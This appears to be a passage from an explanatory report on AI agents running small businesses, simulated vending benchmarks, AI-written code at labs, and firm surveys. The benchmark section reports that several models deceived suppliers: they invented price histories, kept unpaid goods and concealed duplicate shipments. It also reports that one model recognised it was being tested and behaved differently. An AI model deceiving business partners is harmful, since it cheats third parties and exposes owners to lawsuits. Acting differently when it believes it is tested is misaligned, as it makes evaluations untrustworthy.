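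Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the agent repeated orders because its context was limited. Once an old order dropped out of the context, the agent could not take it into account when placing new ones. Even a business with one agent can therefore have something like a coordination problem, when information from the agent's earlier work doesn't reach its later work. This case is among the easier ones to fix, since a stock list would have shown the agent how many napkins it already had.

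The eggs are a different case because the baristas knew there was no stove, and the agent either didn't know or didn't connect that fact with the order. In both businesses the agent depended on people to notice what was happening in the room, so these trials test whether AI can manage a human staff. People are harder to manage than other agents in some ways, since baristas can't read every message the moment it arrives, but easier in others, since they will point out that an order makes no sense.

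### Simulated businesses

Trials with real money are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers also use simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, and decides what to stock. Some suppliers overcharge or go bankrupt, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages from September 2026:

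| Model | Developer | Balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The best score has been rising by about $820 a month. Models can run this business at a profit and keep track of it over thousands of messages, which was in doubt when Andon Labs designed the test.

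The scores have been poor predictors of results in the trial with real companies, though. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), but made 11 of the 12 real sales a few weeks later. During the November test, it had recognised that it was in a simulation and recalled the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, bargained weakly, and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the top-scoring model, sold nothing to real customers.

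A likely reason for the mismatch is that the simulation supplies the customers. A machine's sales depend on factors such as price, season and weather, and customers don't have to find out about the machine first. In the real trials, most of the agents failed because they couldn't find customers. A simulation can show that a model stays organised for a year, but it can only test the parts of a business that its designers included.

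High scores may also depend on behaviour that no owner should want. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers. Opus made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. A real company that did this would risk lawsuits and might run out of suppliers. Single agents made these decisions too, and running each business with several agents based on the same model would probably not have helped.

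Andon Labs also has a version in which several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can trade with one another but are scored separately. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games between these three models, all of which ended with less money than they made alone. This version tests competition between firms; testing coordination within a firm would require several agents with different jobs and a single bank account.

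There is also evidence that models still fall short on a single employee's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. If models aren't yet reliable enough to be good employees, a business run by one could fail even if it had no coordination problems.

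### Buying a company for an AI to run

All these businesses were tiny, and most were new. In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced a more ambitious test. It plans to buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million and let its AI take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while gradually reducing the role of people. It aims to double the company's revenue in six months, according to Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. Skyfall does not appear to have announced a purchase by early December.

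An existing company would be a better test in some respects. It would already have customers, so the AI wouldn't fail just because websites blocked its attempts to advertise. It would also have several functions that affect one another, such as marketing and support. Six months would be long enough for a bad decision in one to cause problems in another.

But doubling revenue is a poor measure of success. Claude's funeral business shows how an agent can raise revenue by spending more on advertising than it brings in, and a company with a million-dollar backer could do this for six months. Profit and the number of customers who stay would be better measures. Skyfall would also need to compare the company with similar ones run by people, since some small software companies double their revenue anyway. And if people make the difficult decisions during the handover, it will be hard to know how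 much of the result is due to the AI.

BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that Skyfall's founders previously sold an AI company to Microsoft and that Skyfall's investors include Inovia Capital and Garage Capital. The founders argue that language models are the wrong basis for running a company. They are developing "enterprise world models", which are meant to keep learning and to predict how a business will respond to decisions. They first tried their system on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a video game about managing a theme park. Skyfall's own benchmark found that current models did well on simple tasks but struggled when decisions had long-term consequences. This agrees with the real trials, but Skyfall has a commercial interest in the result because it is selling an alternative.

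### Companies where AI writes most of the code

Other evidence comes from large companies where AI does most of one kind of work but people still run everything. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

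Anthropic's own estimate is far lower. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous about what counts as leading.

The difference between 90% and 26% shows roughly how far doing the most common task is from being in charge of the work. It also shows why a 45-fold increase in code needn't bring a similar increase in results. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time, the same staff could do 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much as before. The real gain could be larger because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, but the amount of code doesn't measure that gain. The software company in the earlier examples could write 45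 times as much code without producing anything more that its clients wanted to buy.

Google DeepMind's figures sound less impressive than Anthropic's but may describe a similar situation. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic counts who wrote the code, while Google DeepMind counts whether a person was involved. If an engineer asks AI for a change, rejects the first version and accepts the second, the change is both written by AI and steered by a person, so both companies could score about 90% on both measures.

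In October Google DeepMind also checked whether its own progress had sped up and found no significant acceleration. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more organisational investment. So AI had taken over most of a central task without making the organisation noticeably faster at its main job.

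The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. Progress might have slowed without AI's help, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI could be a major factor in keeping the rate steady. Things could also have changed between October and November. But an interview contains no measurements, and the head of a laboratory has reasons to sound optimistic, so the October findings deserve more weight for now.

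These figures don't show why people are still involved. Engineers may steer a change because the AI would otherwise get it wrong, because only they know what another team is planning, or because the company requires a person to approve it. The first reason would go away as agents became more reliable and could complete longer chains of tasks. The second is a coordination problem, and the third is a matter of authority. A laboratory could learn a lot by recording the reason for each intervention, which none of the published figures include.

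### What surveys of firms find

AI companies are unusual because their staff know the technology well and their product is software. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years.

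The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. These predictions are consistent, because producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people means about 1.5% more output per person. A firm with 1,000 employees would lose seven jobs. Even if the reduction were ten times larger, the firm would still have 930 employees.

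A simple explanation for this result is that most people weren't using AI very much. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and even a good tool can't do much for productivity when it is used so little. The result therefore doesn't prove that good performance on tasks fails to make a firm more productive. The survey also dates from early 2026, before companies could buy most of the agents described here, and it records executives' beliefs about AI's effects, which they may find hard to separate from everything else that happened to their firms.

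In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Firms that automate a junior employee's tasks may begin by not replacing her when she leaves, which would show up in hiring long before headcount.

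The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. He calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". National figures like these can rule out that AI is already transforming most firms, but they can't show why any gains are small, because coordination problems, unreliable work, slow approval and lack of use would all produce the same numbers.

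Several writers expect new companies built around AI to take customers from old ones. Surveys of existing firms would also be slow to detect this change. The sample may not include the new companies, and an established firm losing business to them might truthfully report that AI had not affected its own productivity.
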